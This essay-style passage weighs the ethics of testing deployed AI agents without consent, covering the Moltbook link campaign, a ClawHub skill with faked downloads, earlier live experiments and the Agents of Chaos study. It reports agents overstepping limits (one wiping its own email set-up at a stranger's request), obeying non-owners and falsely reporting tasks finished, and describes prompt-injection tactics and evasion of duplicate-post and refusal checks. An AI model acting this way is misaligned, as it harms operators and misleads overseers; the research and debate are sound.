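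*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tests agents on imitations of 24 business services, including Gmail, Salesforce and Jira, which offer the same tools as the real ones. One language model writes a new prompt injection for each run, and another judges whether the attack succeeded. Without a protective filter, the attacks succeeded between 32 and 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. Dingeto and Leeney did not notify any vendors, because the attacks exploited how agents in general handle what they read and never touched a production system.

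However, those percentages are weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed against agents in everyday use. The researchers chose the 215 scenarios from a pool of 1,731, keeping only those in which an attack had at least partly worked on one particular model. They therefore describe the success rates as an upper bound and rely on the ranking of models instead. Researchers can use own-account and mock-service designs to learn whether an attack works and which defence stops it, but not how many agents in the world it would work on.

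### The case for harmless tests without permission

People who defend unauthorised tests usually start by pointing out that attackers are already active. In early 2026 the security firm Koi audited all 2,857 add-ons on ClawHub, a registry for users of the OpenClaw assistant, and found 341 malicious ones. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes Moltbook as already saturated with malicious content and attempted prompt injections. Defenders argue that one more post with a harmless link adds little danger there, just as it would on the open web.

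That is a fair point about risk, but it doesn't give researchers a right to add to that risk. A better argument is that a platform has commercial reasons to look large and safe, and can block findings it would dislike if researchers need its permission. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million autonomous agents. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the security company Wiz found roughly 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 agents each. Users deciding whether to connect an agent with access to their email had good reason to want an outside check.

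Security researchers have also long looked for weak systems without asking each owner first, since often nobody knows who the owners are until someone has looked. *Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026) describes how the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly used search engines such as Shodan, which indexes devices connected to the internet, to find OpenClaw control panels that their owners had exposed by mistake. The panels contained passwords for other services and complete private conversations. O'Reilly could hardly have asked for permission before finding the panels, and most owners would presumably want to know that theirs were exposed.

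Finding an open panel still differs from making someone's agent do something. Defenders of live tests address this difference by limiting what the agent does. Zenity Labs says in *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* that it chose a benign action, opening a web page, to demonstrate influence over strangers' agents without causing damage.

### The Moltbook campaign

Moltbook, a site resembling Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic forums, while people are only supposed to watch. An operator connects an agent by installing a set of instructions. With the default instructions, the agent checks in every 30 minutes, fetches recent posts and decides what to do about them.

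Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security software for agents, wanted to know how many agents were really active, where they ran, and whether posts alone could steer them. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* names the researchers as Stav Cohen and Joao Donato.

They began on the live site with a post written by hand that linked to a page they controlled. It drew five upvotes, several comments and the page's first visits. When they tried to post it again, Moltbook, which bans duplicate posts, suspended the account. A reworded version got no votes or comments.

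The researchers then moved to a laboratory set-up. They copied Moltbook's list of new posts to their own server, replaced one post with their own draft, and had their own agents read the copy. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus, mostly ignored crude injections and skipped or downvoted anything that looked like spam. Stories, open questions and talk about how agents are configured worked much better, so the researchers presented their posts as part of an initiative to help agents coordinate.

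Getting the posts noticed was harder, because a new post stayed visible for only five to ten minutes before spam buried it, and an established account could post only once every half hour. The researchers therefore opened several accounts, waited for the stricter limits on new accounts to lapse, and automated the posting. They varied the tone and structure of each post to get past the duplicate check. They also used their accounts to upvote the posts so that they would look credible. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the researchers.

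In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 unique endpoints in more than 70 countries. Of those endpoints, 468 were in the United States and 72 were in Germany. The page recorded each visitor's IP address, and Zenity Labs published a world map with one point per address. Other agents also began posting variations of the campaign's content on their own.

An overview of Moltbook risks from Zenity, the parent company of Zenity Labs, gives lower totals for the same campaign (over 900 endpoints and 1,400 requests), which may come from an earlier count. A larger problem is that IP addresses don't correspond one-to-one with agents or people. Ten agents in one office can share an address, and one agent on a home connection can use two in a week. A person could also have opened the link. Zenity Labs refers to "over 1,000 unique agents" when it presents the results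 but concludes that it observed "hundreds". Since one person may also run dozens of agents, nobody can say how many people the campaign affected.

Zenity Labs says it used only the platform's intended capabilities. This is accurate for the posting and voting tools, but generous for the campaign as a whole. Moltbook promotes one agent per human, but the researchers ran several accounts. They also rewrote their posts to avoid a safeguard.

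#### Whether anyone was told

Neither the published account nor The Decoder's article mentions an ethics review or any notice to Moltbook or the agents' operators, before or after the campaign. The researchers may have given notice without reporting it. They could probably have reached the platform, since Moltbook had already fixed a serious database fault after at least two parties reported it, according to Kirk.

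Operators were harder to contact because an IP address does not include contact details. But the researchers controlled the page that every agent opened, and could have used it to explain the experiment and how to have an IP address deleted.

### Would the campaign have qualified for a waiver of consent?

The conditions under which a US ethics board may waive consent are a useful check on both views. After the Menlo Report, a revision of the Common Rule added a fifth condition to the four already described. To meet it, research that uses identifiable private information must be impracticable to carry out without that information in identifiable form. Zenity is a private company and may have had no board to ask, so the verdicts below apply each view's reasoning to a hypothetical review.

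| Condition | If permission is essential | If harmless tests are acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Not shown, because the testers did not know what each agent could do | Met, because agents open links routinely and the page did nothing to them |
| No adverse effect on rights and welfare | Not met, because strangers steered people's agents by deception and logged their addresses | Met, because operators had sent their agents to read strangers' posts, and websites commonly log addresses |
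| Impracticable without a waiver | Not met, because the testers could have asked the platform or recruited volunteers | Met, because nobody had a list of operators, and a warning could have changed the result |
| Information afterwards, where appropriate | Not met, because no operator learned that their own agent had taken part | Met by the public report and map |
| Identifiable information only where the research needs it | Not met, because the testers could have given volunteers' agents code names instead of logging strangers' addresses | Met, because the testers could not tell new visitors from repeat ones without addresses |

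The defenders have the better case on risk. A visit to a plain web page costs an operator a fraction of a cent in model use, and at worst might set off an alarm at a company that monitors its network. The main doubt is about what happened once other agents began posting their own versions. The researchers no longer controlled the wording, and somebody else's agent might have read those versions as an instruction to do something different. No one has reported that this caused harm, but a board would still have wanted to know how the researchers planned to withdraw their posts and deal with the copies.

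The second condition is harder to judge. An operator who connects an agent to a public forum can expect it to meet advertising and nonsense, but it is less clear that they accept being studied in a company's research. EU regulators often treat IP addresses as personal data, and the campaign collected them from several EU countries. The map also seems unnecessary. A table of totals by country would have supported the same conclusions without plotting each connection, so a board could reasonably have approved the count and refused the map.

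I think the campaign would fail the third condition, at least as the researchers carried it out. The defenders are right that the researchers couldn't have asked a thousand unknown operators. But Moltbook could have counted active agents from its server records, and the published account gives no sign that anyone asked it to. Other researchers learned a good deal just by reading the site. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by 10a Labs, analysed 228,684 Moltbook posts from more than 39,500 accounts over seventeen days. Reading posts can't show how many agents would open a stranger's link, so a live test could still add something. For that test, the researchers could have asked volunteers to connect their agents without telling them which posts were tests. If Moltbook had refused to help and volunteers had proved too unlike ordinary users, the case for a waiver would have been much stronger.

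The size of the test also matters. The first few dozen visits were enough to show that strangers' agents would follow a link. The other several hundred endpoints contributed to the head count and the map, which are interesting but less urgent for security.

A public report is better than not informing people afterwards at all, and it may be all that a board would demand where researchers can't identify the participants. But an operator who reads the report still can't easily tell whether their own agent took part. A notice on the linked page would have taken almost no effort, although an agent might not have passed it on.

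The fifth condition applies only if a board treats IP addresses as identifiable. The researchers needed the addresses to recognise repeat visits and look up countries, so the count would probably meet the condition. A board could have required them to delete the addresses after the count.

### Tenable's interviews and the ClawHub skill

A much smaller test on Moltbook was in some ways more intrusive. In *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, a researcher at the security company Tenable describes registering a few accounts and posing as a bot. The researcher invited other agents to an interview and asked what they liked about the site and about "their humans". Some replies gave the humans' first names or hobbies, and one mentioned cameras in a chicken coop. The researcher then asked agents for information about the computers they ran on and posted a command to see whether any would run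 it. These attempts had "minimal success", though they elicited some information.

Tenable's test involved far fewer agents than the link campaign, but it sought facts about particular people and published some of the answers. Those people had not agreed to an interview and may not have known that one took place. As the researcher says, none of the details was very sensitive, but the questions were open-ended, and an agent could have revealed something more sensitive. A tester can build a web page that does nothing, but has much less control over how an agent answers a question. The report does not mention debriefing the operators.

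O'Reilly's test instead required people to install a skill, a package of instructions and code that extends OpenClaw. Users get skills from ClawHub, where other people publish them. In January 2026 O'Reilly published one there, advertised as helping users think like Elon Musk. The registry did not check whether the same person was downloading a skill repeatedly, so he ran a short script that raised his download count above 4,000. MITRE (2026), which catalogues attacks on AI systems, reports over 4,000 downloads within an hour. Nearly all of these were O'Reilly's own, so the figure is not a count of victims. The real victims, according to The Stack, were developers in seven countries, and O'Reilly ended the experiment himself.

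When one of them used the skill, it contacted O'Reilly's server and displayed a message that they had been "harmlessly" hacked. In 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, O'Reilly says that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, started pushing fixes at once, and that O'Reilly submitted fixes himself because he wanted the project to succeed. But Steinberger complained, in a post that The Stack quotes, that people treated his free hobby project like a multi-million dollar business and that researchers were demanding payment.

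O'Reilly informed people better than the Moltbook researchers did, since anyone who triggered the skill found out immediately. But he ran his own code on strangers' computers, which is a more serious intrusion than persuading an agent to open a page. He also used a false download count to win their trust. Anyone who thinks consent is essential would reject the test for that reason alone, whatever the on-screen message said.

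An unlabelled test like this one can distort the evidence that other defenders rely on. Chang, Narajala and Habler, of the network company Cisco, ran the same skill through a new scanning tool and reported nine security findings, two of them critical. They called it "functionally malware" and used it to illustrate how malicious actors can manufacture popularity, but didn't mention that it was a researcher's demonstration. Their technical description may well be right, since the skill did send data to an outside server without telling the user first. But a reader would think that a criminal had reached the top of ClawHub's rankings.

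### Where the views part

The two sides disagree about what an operator consents to by connecting an agent to a public site. Defenders of live tests think the operator accepts exposure to strangers' text. This seems right about ordinary posts, and perhaps about a single link, but it doesn't follow that the operator has agreed to be studied. Someone who walks through a busy station knows she might be pickpocketed, but she hasn't agreed to let researchers try it on her. Kirk also observes that people were connecting agents to sensitive systems with little idea of the consequences, which makes it hard to treat the connection as informed consent to anything.

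The two sides disagree about what makes a test contained because they treat its unknown effects differently. Those who defend testing without permission consider a harmless payload enough, while those who require permission point out that the tester designs only the payload and that the outcome also depends on the agent, its operator and other readers. In both the link campaign and the ClawHub test, the payload stayed within its limits but related material spread beyond them, as copied posts in one case and a misleading malware report in the other. I think this is a good reason to require a clean-up plan and clear public labelling afterwards. It is a weaker reason to ban such tests, because the spread is not known to have hurt anyone in either case.

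The benefit of a test on strangers depends on how much it adds to what people could learn without one. ClawHub offers some evidence. In February 2026 OpenClaw announced that it would scan every skill for malicious behaviour and that O'Reilly had become its lead security advisor. His demonstration probably helped bring this about. But Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the scanning to published findings about real malicious campaigns. Researchers could make such findings without planting anything. Unit 42 later ran its own search and found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked, and OpenClaw deleted all five after receiving the report.

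O'Reilly's publicity did not settle the problem of fake popularity either. *Hijacking trust*, by another security firm, Silverfort, describes how the firm pushed its own skill to the top of a ClawHub category by inflating the download count. Users and their agents ran the skill 3,900 times in six days, in over 50 cities. According to Rankiteo's *OpenClaw*, a secondary account, the skill collected usernames and domain names, which goes well beyond a harmless signal. *OpenClaw* also states that Silverfort reported the fault on 16 March 2026 and that OpenClaw fixed it within 24 hours. Silverfort could have shown that the counter was open to abuse by inflating the count of a skill that did nothing when installed. The 3,900 executions also showed how many users and agents would trust the count, but the two views differ on whether learning this justified running the skill on strangers' machines.

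## Consent and deception in past experiments on live systems

Researchers argued about consent to live tests well before AI agents came into wide use. Seven experiments between 2014 and 2025 involved software, websites or forums that other people were using, and in most the researchers did not ask those people first. All but one drew heavy criticism. The best-documented ones involved flawed patches for Linux, emails disguised as privacy requests, and AI accounts on Reddit.

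### The flawed Linux patches

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used Gmail accounts under invented names to email deliberately flawed code to the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's web servers. They wanted to show that an attacker could get a security hole past the developers' review. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, to the kernel, the core of Linux. Developers known as maintainers review each patch, some of them in their spare time.

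Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, describe finding three “immature vulnerabilities”, places where the code already meets every condition for a security fault except one. For instance, a program may have released a block of memory that nothing uses afterwards. A patch that fixes a small, genuine bug nearby can add a later use of that memory, creating a fault that an attacker can exploit. For each of the three places, Wu and Lu wrote an incorrect patch and a correct one. They emailed the incorrect patch and say that, once a maintainer replied that it looked good, they pointed out the fault and supplied the correct version.

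The researchers had not consulted an ethics board because they did not consider the work research on humans. A leading security conference, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, accepted their paper, and Lu posted the abstract on Twitter in November 2020. Four security specialists, including Linderud and Torres-Arias, then complained to the conference in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*. They argued that the developers were human subjects and already overburdened, and warned that automated systems might copy a flawed patch into other versions of Linux without copying the later correction. The conference chairs referred the researchers to their university's ethics board, which ruled that the study was not human-subjects research.

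Wu and Lu defended the study on similar grounds. They had studied a process, not individuals, and had collected no personal data. None of the flawed patches entered Linux, each was under five lines long, and the correct versions fixed three real bugs. They admitted wasting maintainers' time and apologised.

The conference's later investigation confirmed that Linux had not accepted the flawed patches (IEEE S&P, 2021). But maintainers had rejected them for various reasons, not necessarily because they noticed the faults, and the paper's account of the experiment was misleading in places. The conference committee concluded that the experiment did not convincingly support the paper's main claims. Three patches were too few to do so, since even maintainers who missed half of all such patches would catch all three one time in eight. The committee thought a controlled experiment on a simulated project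 would have taught at least as much with far less risk. It also found that the ethics board had received too little detail, and said that the committee itself had been wrong to rely on a ruling obtained after the experiment.

The greatest harm came in April 2021, when another member of the group sent some low-quality patches in good faith from a separate project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, mistook them for another experiment. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) reports that he told maintainers to reject patches from the university by default and prepared to reverse 190 earlier ones, with 68 more needing manual review. According to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), 85 developers helped recheck the university's past work. Another developer wrote that he was now much less inclined to accept small fixes from people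 he didn't know. The kernel developers made mistakes too. Machek (2021) pointed out that the university had deceived nobody in 2021 and asked whether the kernel community owed it an apology.

The researchers apologised on 24 April and withdrew the paper two days later. In *An open letter to the Linux community*, published by the University of Minnesota, they said they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been watching for the flawed patches. Wu and Lu (2021) wrote in their withdrawal letter that they should have asked community leaders to approve the goals and methods beforehand. Tesio (2021) still thanked the researchers for a valuable discovery. Tarreau (2021) replied by asking whether Tesio had any consideration for people who review patches in the evening.

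The conference responded by creating a standing ethics committee. The *Researcher Guidelines* in the Linux kernel documentation now allow anyone to study public code and messages, but active research on developers requires their explicit agreement. Under the guidelines, developers have agreed to receive patches sent in good faith, but not intentionally flawed ones.

### Emails that posed as privacy requests

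In late 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University emailed websites to learn how they handle requests under the EU's GDPR and California's CCPA, privacy laws that let people ask a company for the data it holds about them. According to Princeton, an automated system searched each site for the right address and calculated how likely it was to be correct. The system sent an email describing the study if the address was fairly likely to be correct, and one or more emails imitating questions from ordinary users if it was even more likely.

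The open version, such as one that Princeton University (2021) sent on 14 December, began by identifying the researchers. The imitation requests did not mention Princeton or any research, and MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reports that their wording left some recipients worried about regulators or lawsuits. The requests also ended with a timeline for replying, and many site owners took them as a veiled threat, according to Domain Name Wire.

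Princeton's ethics board had ruled that this was not human-subjects research, because the study concerned websites' practices and did not ask for personal information. The researchers compared their method to "secret shopper" studies, in which someone poses as a customer to see how a business behaves. This comparison understates the burden on recipients, because a secret shopper takes up a few minutes of a clerk's paid time, while someone who runs a small website and expects a legal claim may spend an anxious day on it or pay a lawyer. The study's web page said that the researchers knew of no adverse consequences for sites that did not reply, but recipients of the disguised emails could not know this, so the deception added to their burden.

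The deception may also have been unnecessary. The team had already written an honest email, so it could have sent only that email at first and checked whether the answers looked too polished to be typical.

Jonathan Mayer, who led the study, stopped it on 15 December and apologised. The team sent recipients a message that identified the study and told them to disregard the earlier email. It had deleted all the responses by 31 December. Mayer also promised to write and teach a case study on what had gone wrong. This was the most thorough clean-up of the seven cases, and it was possible because the team could still reach the people it had emailed.

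### Undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). They wanted to know whether a language model could change people's minds. They posted more than 1,700 comments on the forum, which had 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

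The AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces the moderators' full statement. A second model guessed each target's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history so that the comments could be tailored to them. Some accounts used the persona of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum bans undisclosed AI content.

An ethics commission approved this study (number 24.04.01) before it began. The approval covered arguments based on people's values, but the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the commission again. They told the forum's volunteer moderators about the study in March 2025, as a disclosure step in the approved plan. The moderators waited for the university to answer their complaint, then told the forum's members in late April. The people who had argued with the AI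 therefore learned about it from the moderators, weeks or months later.

The researchers replied that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. This answers only part of the researchers' defence, because researchers can't use a copy to see whether a real person changes their mind during a live argument. But they could have studied this by recruiting people who agreed to debate with partners that might be AI.

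Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the Reddit experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", and Sara Gilbert of Cornell asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Reddit called the study "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025). The company had not known about it in advance and prepared formal legal demands against the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

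The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish. The ethics commission promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before experiments. The moderators said they would have refused this study but often help researchers who ask first. A refusal would have placed a real burden on the researchers, who would have had to find another forum or recruit volunteers, but that did not justify leaving the moderators out.

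### Four more experiments

The earliest of the other cases concerns Tor, a network that hides its users' identities by passing their traffic through computers run by volunteers. In the first half of 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which also houses CERT/CC, added their own computers to the network to mark and trace traffic and identify people who used or ran hidden websites. They had planned a conference talk about the work, but the organisers cancelled it at the university's request. The Tor Project removed the computers that July, changed its software, and said it had seen no sign that an ethics board had overseen the work. The FBI later subpoenaed the institute and obtained users' addresses. The university defended itself publicly mainly by saying that it obeys lawful subpoenas. A promise to conduct the research carefully could not have removed this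 risk to Tor users. The Tor Project has since set up a research safety board that advises researchers who submit their plans in advance.

Encore, presented at the networking conference SIGCOMM in 2015, measured internet censorship. Website owners added a short piece of code to their pages that made visitors' browsers try to load material from sites that might be blocked. Visitors did not know about these requests, and some lived in countries where making them might attract police attention. Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster, who built Encore, consulted ethics boards at two universities, which both declined to review it because it was not human-subjects research. They argued that asking for consent would drastically shrink the study and might endanger people, who could no longer say they hadn't known. They also limited their tests to large, popular sites such as Facebook. SIGCOMM published the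 paper but declined, in a note at the top, to endorse the experiments. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, name Encore and the Linux patches among the controversies behind the growing interest in research ethics at security conferences.

In February 2021, Alex Birsan published a test that had got his code installed at more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft. Companies often build software from both private and public code packages, and some of their tools would fetch a public package if it had the same name as a private one and a higher version number. Birsan found the names of private packages and uploaded his own packages to public registries under those names. When a company's computer installed one, the package sent him the machine's name, the user name and the folder, and did nothing else. Birsan said every organisation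 he targeted had allowed testing, through either a public bug bounty or a private agreement. The organisations fixed their systems and paid him over $130,000. The publicity also prompted other people to upload hundreds of copycat packages.

AI Village, a non-adversarial project, gives AI agents their own computers and email accounts and lets the public watch them pursue a goal. In December 2025 the goal was to perform random acts of kindness, and on Christmas Day one agent sent an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. Pike responded with a furious public post attacking the AI industry for damaging the planet and society and for its spending on equipment. Other commentators, including Simon Willison, objected that the project had used strangers for a demonstration. The organisers then told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

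### What separates accepted tests from condemned ones

| Case | Agreement beforehand | Chance to opt out | What people learned afterwards | Resulting fix | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux patches | None | None | Wu and Lu say they corrected each patch; the conference found no debriefing | Three minor bugs, by the researchers' account | Condemned |
| Privacy emails | None | They could ignore the email, but didn't know this was safe | A follow-up message to recipients | None | Condemned; the lead researcher apologised |
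| r/changemyview | From an ethics commission only | None | A notice to moderators, who told members | None | Condemned |
| Tor | None | None | A public warning from the Tor Project | Changes to Tor | Condemned |
| Encore | From website owners, not visitors | None in practice | The published paper | None | Published with a disclaimer |
| Birsan's packages | From the companies | Companies could set limits on testing | Private reports to the companies | Safer build systems | Accepted and rewarded |
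| AI Village emails | None from recipients | None before the first email | The sender was openly an AI | New instructions for the agents | Criticised |

Ethics review was a poor predictor of how people judged these experiments. Boards approved, cleared or declined to review four of the six that drew criticism. In three of those four, this was because the work did not count as human-subjects research, so nobody was responsible for asking whether it might still hurt someone. The Linux and Tor experiments were criticized even though each led to a useful fix.

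Deception matters less than the angriest reactions suggest. Birsan deceived the companies' software, and the employees at those computers did not know about the test. Researchers also deceive people directly in studies that cause no scandal. Participants in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) agreed to talk to a chatbot that imitates human behaviour, but did not know which conversational strategies it would use. The researchers revealed these in stages during an interview, then explained the whole design and let people withdraw. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) gave details about their work and rated phishing emails that an AI had written from those details. They knew the emails were simulated. Such a study can measure how convincing an email seems, but not how many people would click on it during a busy workday.

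*Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a system that poses as a potential victim and talks to online scammers, who had not agreed to take part. The researchers never contact anyone first, and while developing the system they had a human approve the first ten exchanges with each correspondent. They disclosed the deception to their ethics board and asked it to waive consent. The scammers have little ground for complaint, because they started the conversations and were trying to rob the other party. A maintainer who reviews patches for strangers, or a person who asks for arguments on a forum, has much more reason to object to being deceived.

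The clearest difference between these experiments is whether someone with authority over the system agreed beforehand. One reader in the LWN discussion compared the Linux patches to the fake phishing emails his employer sends to staff, who don't individually consent. Another replied that a manager has authorised those emails and that employees have usually accepted terms covering them. Such authorisation also explains why Birsan could test companies without asking each of their programmers.

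The companies Birsan tested had agreed to testing and also had paid security teams, while much of the burden in the other cases fell on volunteers, owners of small websites or private individuals. We can't tell from seven famous cases which difference mattered more. The two probably go together, because an organisation that invites tests usually has staff to deal with the results.

Asking for consent can be less trouble than researchers fear. The study reported in *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software* (2023) began just after the Linux affair, and its researchers chose to be open with the projects they studied. Some participants thought this was more caution than necessary because their projects were already public. The study only observed projects, so it doesn't show that projects would agree to an attack.

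### Is an agent's operator a research subject?

An AI agent is not a living individual, so it can't be a human subject under US rules. Its operator might be, if the tester obtains data *about* the operator by interacting with them or their surroundings. Wu and Lu relied on this distinction when they said they studied a process, as did Princeton's board when it cleared a study of websites.

Whether an agent's operator counts as a research subject depends on the finding. A report that a model followed a planted instruction in 8 percent of attempts is about software, while a report that the operator had switched off approval for payments, or took three days to notice a stolen password, is about a person's behavior. If the result would be the same with somebody else running the same agent with the same settings, the operator is probably not a subject. Many cases are mixed, because many live tests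 aim to learn which settings people choose.

A company is not a living individual either, but the person who configured its agent is. A report that identifies the company may effectively identify that person, especially if the business is small.

Researchers have reason to ask an operator's permission even if no regulation requires it. The committee that reviewed the Linux paper never agreed on whether the developers were human subjects, but it had no doubt that the study violated the autonomy of people it affected. A test of a deployed agent affects its operator in a similar way, because the operator pays for the model's use, investigates strange behaviour and answers to anyone the agent has bothered.

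The kernel project's rule applies well to an operator who connects an agent to a public inbox or bug tracker. The operator agrees to receive good-faith messages, however confused, but not ones written to mislead the agent. Unlike a maintainer, an operator can program the agent to ignore strangers, and so has arguably chosen the exposure. That is a fair reason to blame a careless operator for the damage a criminal does, but it does not give a researcher permission to mislead the agent.

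Getting consent would have been harder for the Linux researchers than for most agent testers, because they were testing the vigilance of the same people whose permission they needed. An agent's operator, if asked, might still tighten the agent's settings before the test, which would spoil a survey of typical settings. Agreeing on a test at an unannounced time within the next three months would reduce this problem but not remove it.

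Finding the operator at all is a harder problem, as the Moltbook campaign showed. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a protocol for tracing an agent to its owner with the help of the model vendor, and recommends that only authorised parties be allowed to make such requests and that each request be reviewed before anyone acts on it. A vendor that adopted the protocol could perhaps forward a tester's request for consent, or a notice after the test, without revealing the operator's name. The protocol has been tested only on synthetic data and isolated systems, and a determined operator could evade it, though an honest one would have little reason to.

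### Whether deceiving a program wrongs anyone

Defenders of live tests can argue that this reasoning borrows too much from experiments on people. A lie wrongs someone because it exploits their trust and leads them to act on false beliefs about their own affairs. Leaving aside whether AI systems could have interests, a program has no affairs of its own, and people don't regard it as a victim when a false message fools it. Security teams routinely deceive machines, for example with decoy servers that attract malicious software. Under the kernel guidelines, flawed patches are objectionable because they drain developers' time, effort and morale, and an agent doesn't have morale.

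This argument is right about the program, and it explains why nobody needs consent to trick their own agent in a test copy, however elaborate the lie. But it doesn't cover the person the agent works for. A tester who tricks a stranger's agent uses that stranger's accounts, money and reputation without permission, and it matters little whether the trick counts as a lie.

A tester's false story can also deceive people. Many agents ask their operator to approve risky actions, and an agent that has accepted the story will repeat it in the request. An operator who then clicks "approve" has been deceived by a tester who may never have written to a human being. The agent may also pass the story on in a report or an email to a colleague. The recipients are in much the same position as the members of r/changemyview, except that the tester doesn't know who they are.

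In the Zurich study, researchers deceived a model in a way that affected people. According to press reports on the draft paper, their instructions told the model that the Reddit users had given informed consent, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. The users had not consented. The false statement did not harm the model, but it was meant to keep the model from refusing to profile the users, and such a refusal was one of the few protections they had.

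Even a harmless trick can create a lot of work for the operator. After the Linux developers learned of three bad patches, they rechecked years of the university's honest work because they could no longer tell which patches to trust. An operator who finds that a stranger has been steering an agent faces the same uncertainty, and a careful one would replace the agent's passwords and review everything it had done since the message arrived, even if the agent had only opened a blank page. The tester can spare the operator most of this work by explaining the test immediately and proving that it was a test, for instance by having given the platform the exact text of the message beforehand.

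## What live tests reveal and whether they can be kept within bounds

People who disagree about consent also tend to disagree about whether a live test shows anything that a simulation would miss, and whether testers can keep it from harming outsiders. The evidence on both questions improved a good deal in 2026. In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers attacked working agents they had set up themselves, mostly among people who had agreed to take part. A few months later, several AI companies learned that cybersecurity tests they had thought were sealed simulations had resulted in break-ins at real companies.

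### Agents of Chaos

Shapira and colleagues built six agents with OpenClaw in February 2026. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, files that persisted from day to day, and access to one of two servers on Discord, a group chat service. Each agent could run commands on its machine without restriction and rewrite any file in its workspace, including its own operating instructions. The person who set up each agent was its owner and could change its permissions.

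The main precaution was to keep the agents off personal computers. An OpenClaw assistant on its owner's machine can by default reach the files and passwords there. Shapira and colleagues instead gave each agent a separate virtual machine, required a token to open its control page, and kept the Discord servers private. An owner could then grant access to one service at a time, such as read-only access to a calendar. This protected the researchers' data, but the agents could still reach the outside world. They could send email, and the researchers also installed a browser tool and the software for using Moltbook.

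The researchers began the study by giving the agents the names of people in the lab and telling them to send each person a greeting. Some agents couldn't find the right email address, and the researchers had to correct them over Discord. An agent that guesses wrong may write to a stranger, so even the greeting carried a small risk to bystanders. The team then invited everyone in the lab and some collaborators to break the agents however they liked. Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks. They impersonated owners, tried to exhaust the agents' resources, and planted instructions in outside documents and in the agents' memory.

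The first of the eleven case studies shows how a small request can escalate. A researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep an invented password secret. Ash agreed, but later revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was. The researcher then asked it to delete the email containing the password, but Ash had no tool for deleting email. It offered partial solutions, and when she kept pressing, it suggested the "nuclear" option of resetting its whole email set-up. Ash twice asked her to confirm, rather than its owner, and she approved both times. It then carried out the reset and lost access to its mail, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

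Other agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and got stuck in loops that wasted computing resources. People also succeeded in impersonating owners. Agents passed unsafe practices on to one another and spread a defamatory story among themselves. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of its machine showed otherwise. Shapira and colleagues count at least ten significant security breaches.

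They also describe five attacks that failed. In one, an agent refused to help forge an email's sender, and in another, agents coordinated over a suspicious request. Reports of live tests often leave out such failures, which makes the successes look more typical than they are.

### What needed a live deployment

The wiped mailbox is a good example of what a simulation tends to miss, because the trouble began with a missing delete tool. Someone who builds a simulated mailbox will usually include a delete tool, or leave it out on purpose, with some idea of what might follow.

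Other problems took days to appear. The team told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop. Refining the instruction took several days. A test that runs each task once from a clean start would probably not reveal this problem.

Many of the findings hardly needed a live deployment. A researcher with two accounts and a test copy of an agent could learn in an afternoon whether it obeys someone who isn't its owner. One case study concerns agents reflecting the values of the company that trained their model, and a researcher could study that in an ordinary chat window.

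"Live" therefore covers two separate things, real software that keeps running and real strangers who come into contact with it. *Agents of Chaos* depended on the first. It's hard to find a result in it that depended on the second, which weakens the case for using strangers' agents to discover new kinds of failure. It doesn't affect the case for using them to learn how common a failure is, as the Moltbook campaign aimed to do, because a test on six agents in a lab can't measure that.

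The study can't provide failure rates either, and Shapira and colleagues say they didn't try to estimate any. They argue that a single counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, as in penetration testing. That is right, but an operator deciding which permission to remove first would like to know whether an agent leaks its mail one time in three or one in three thousand.

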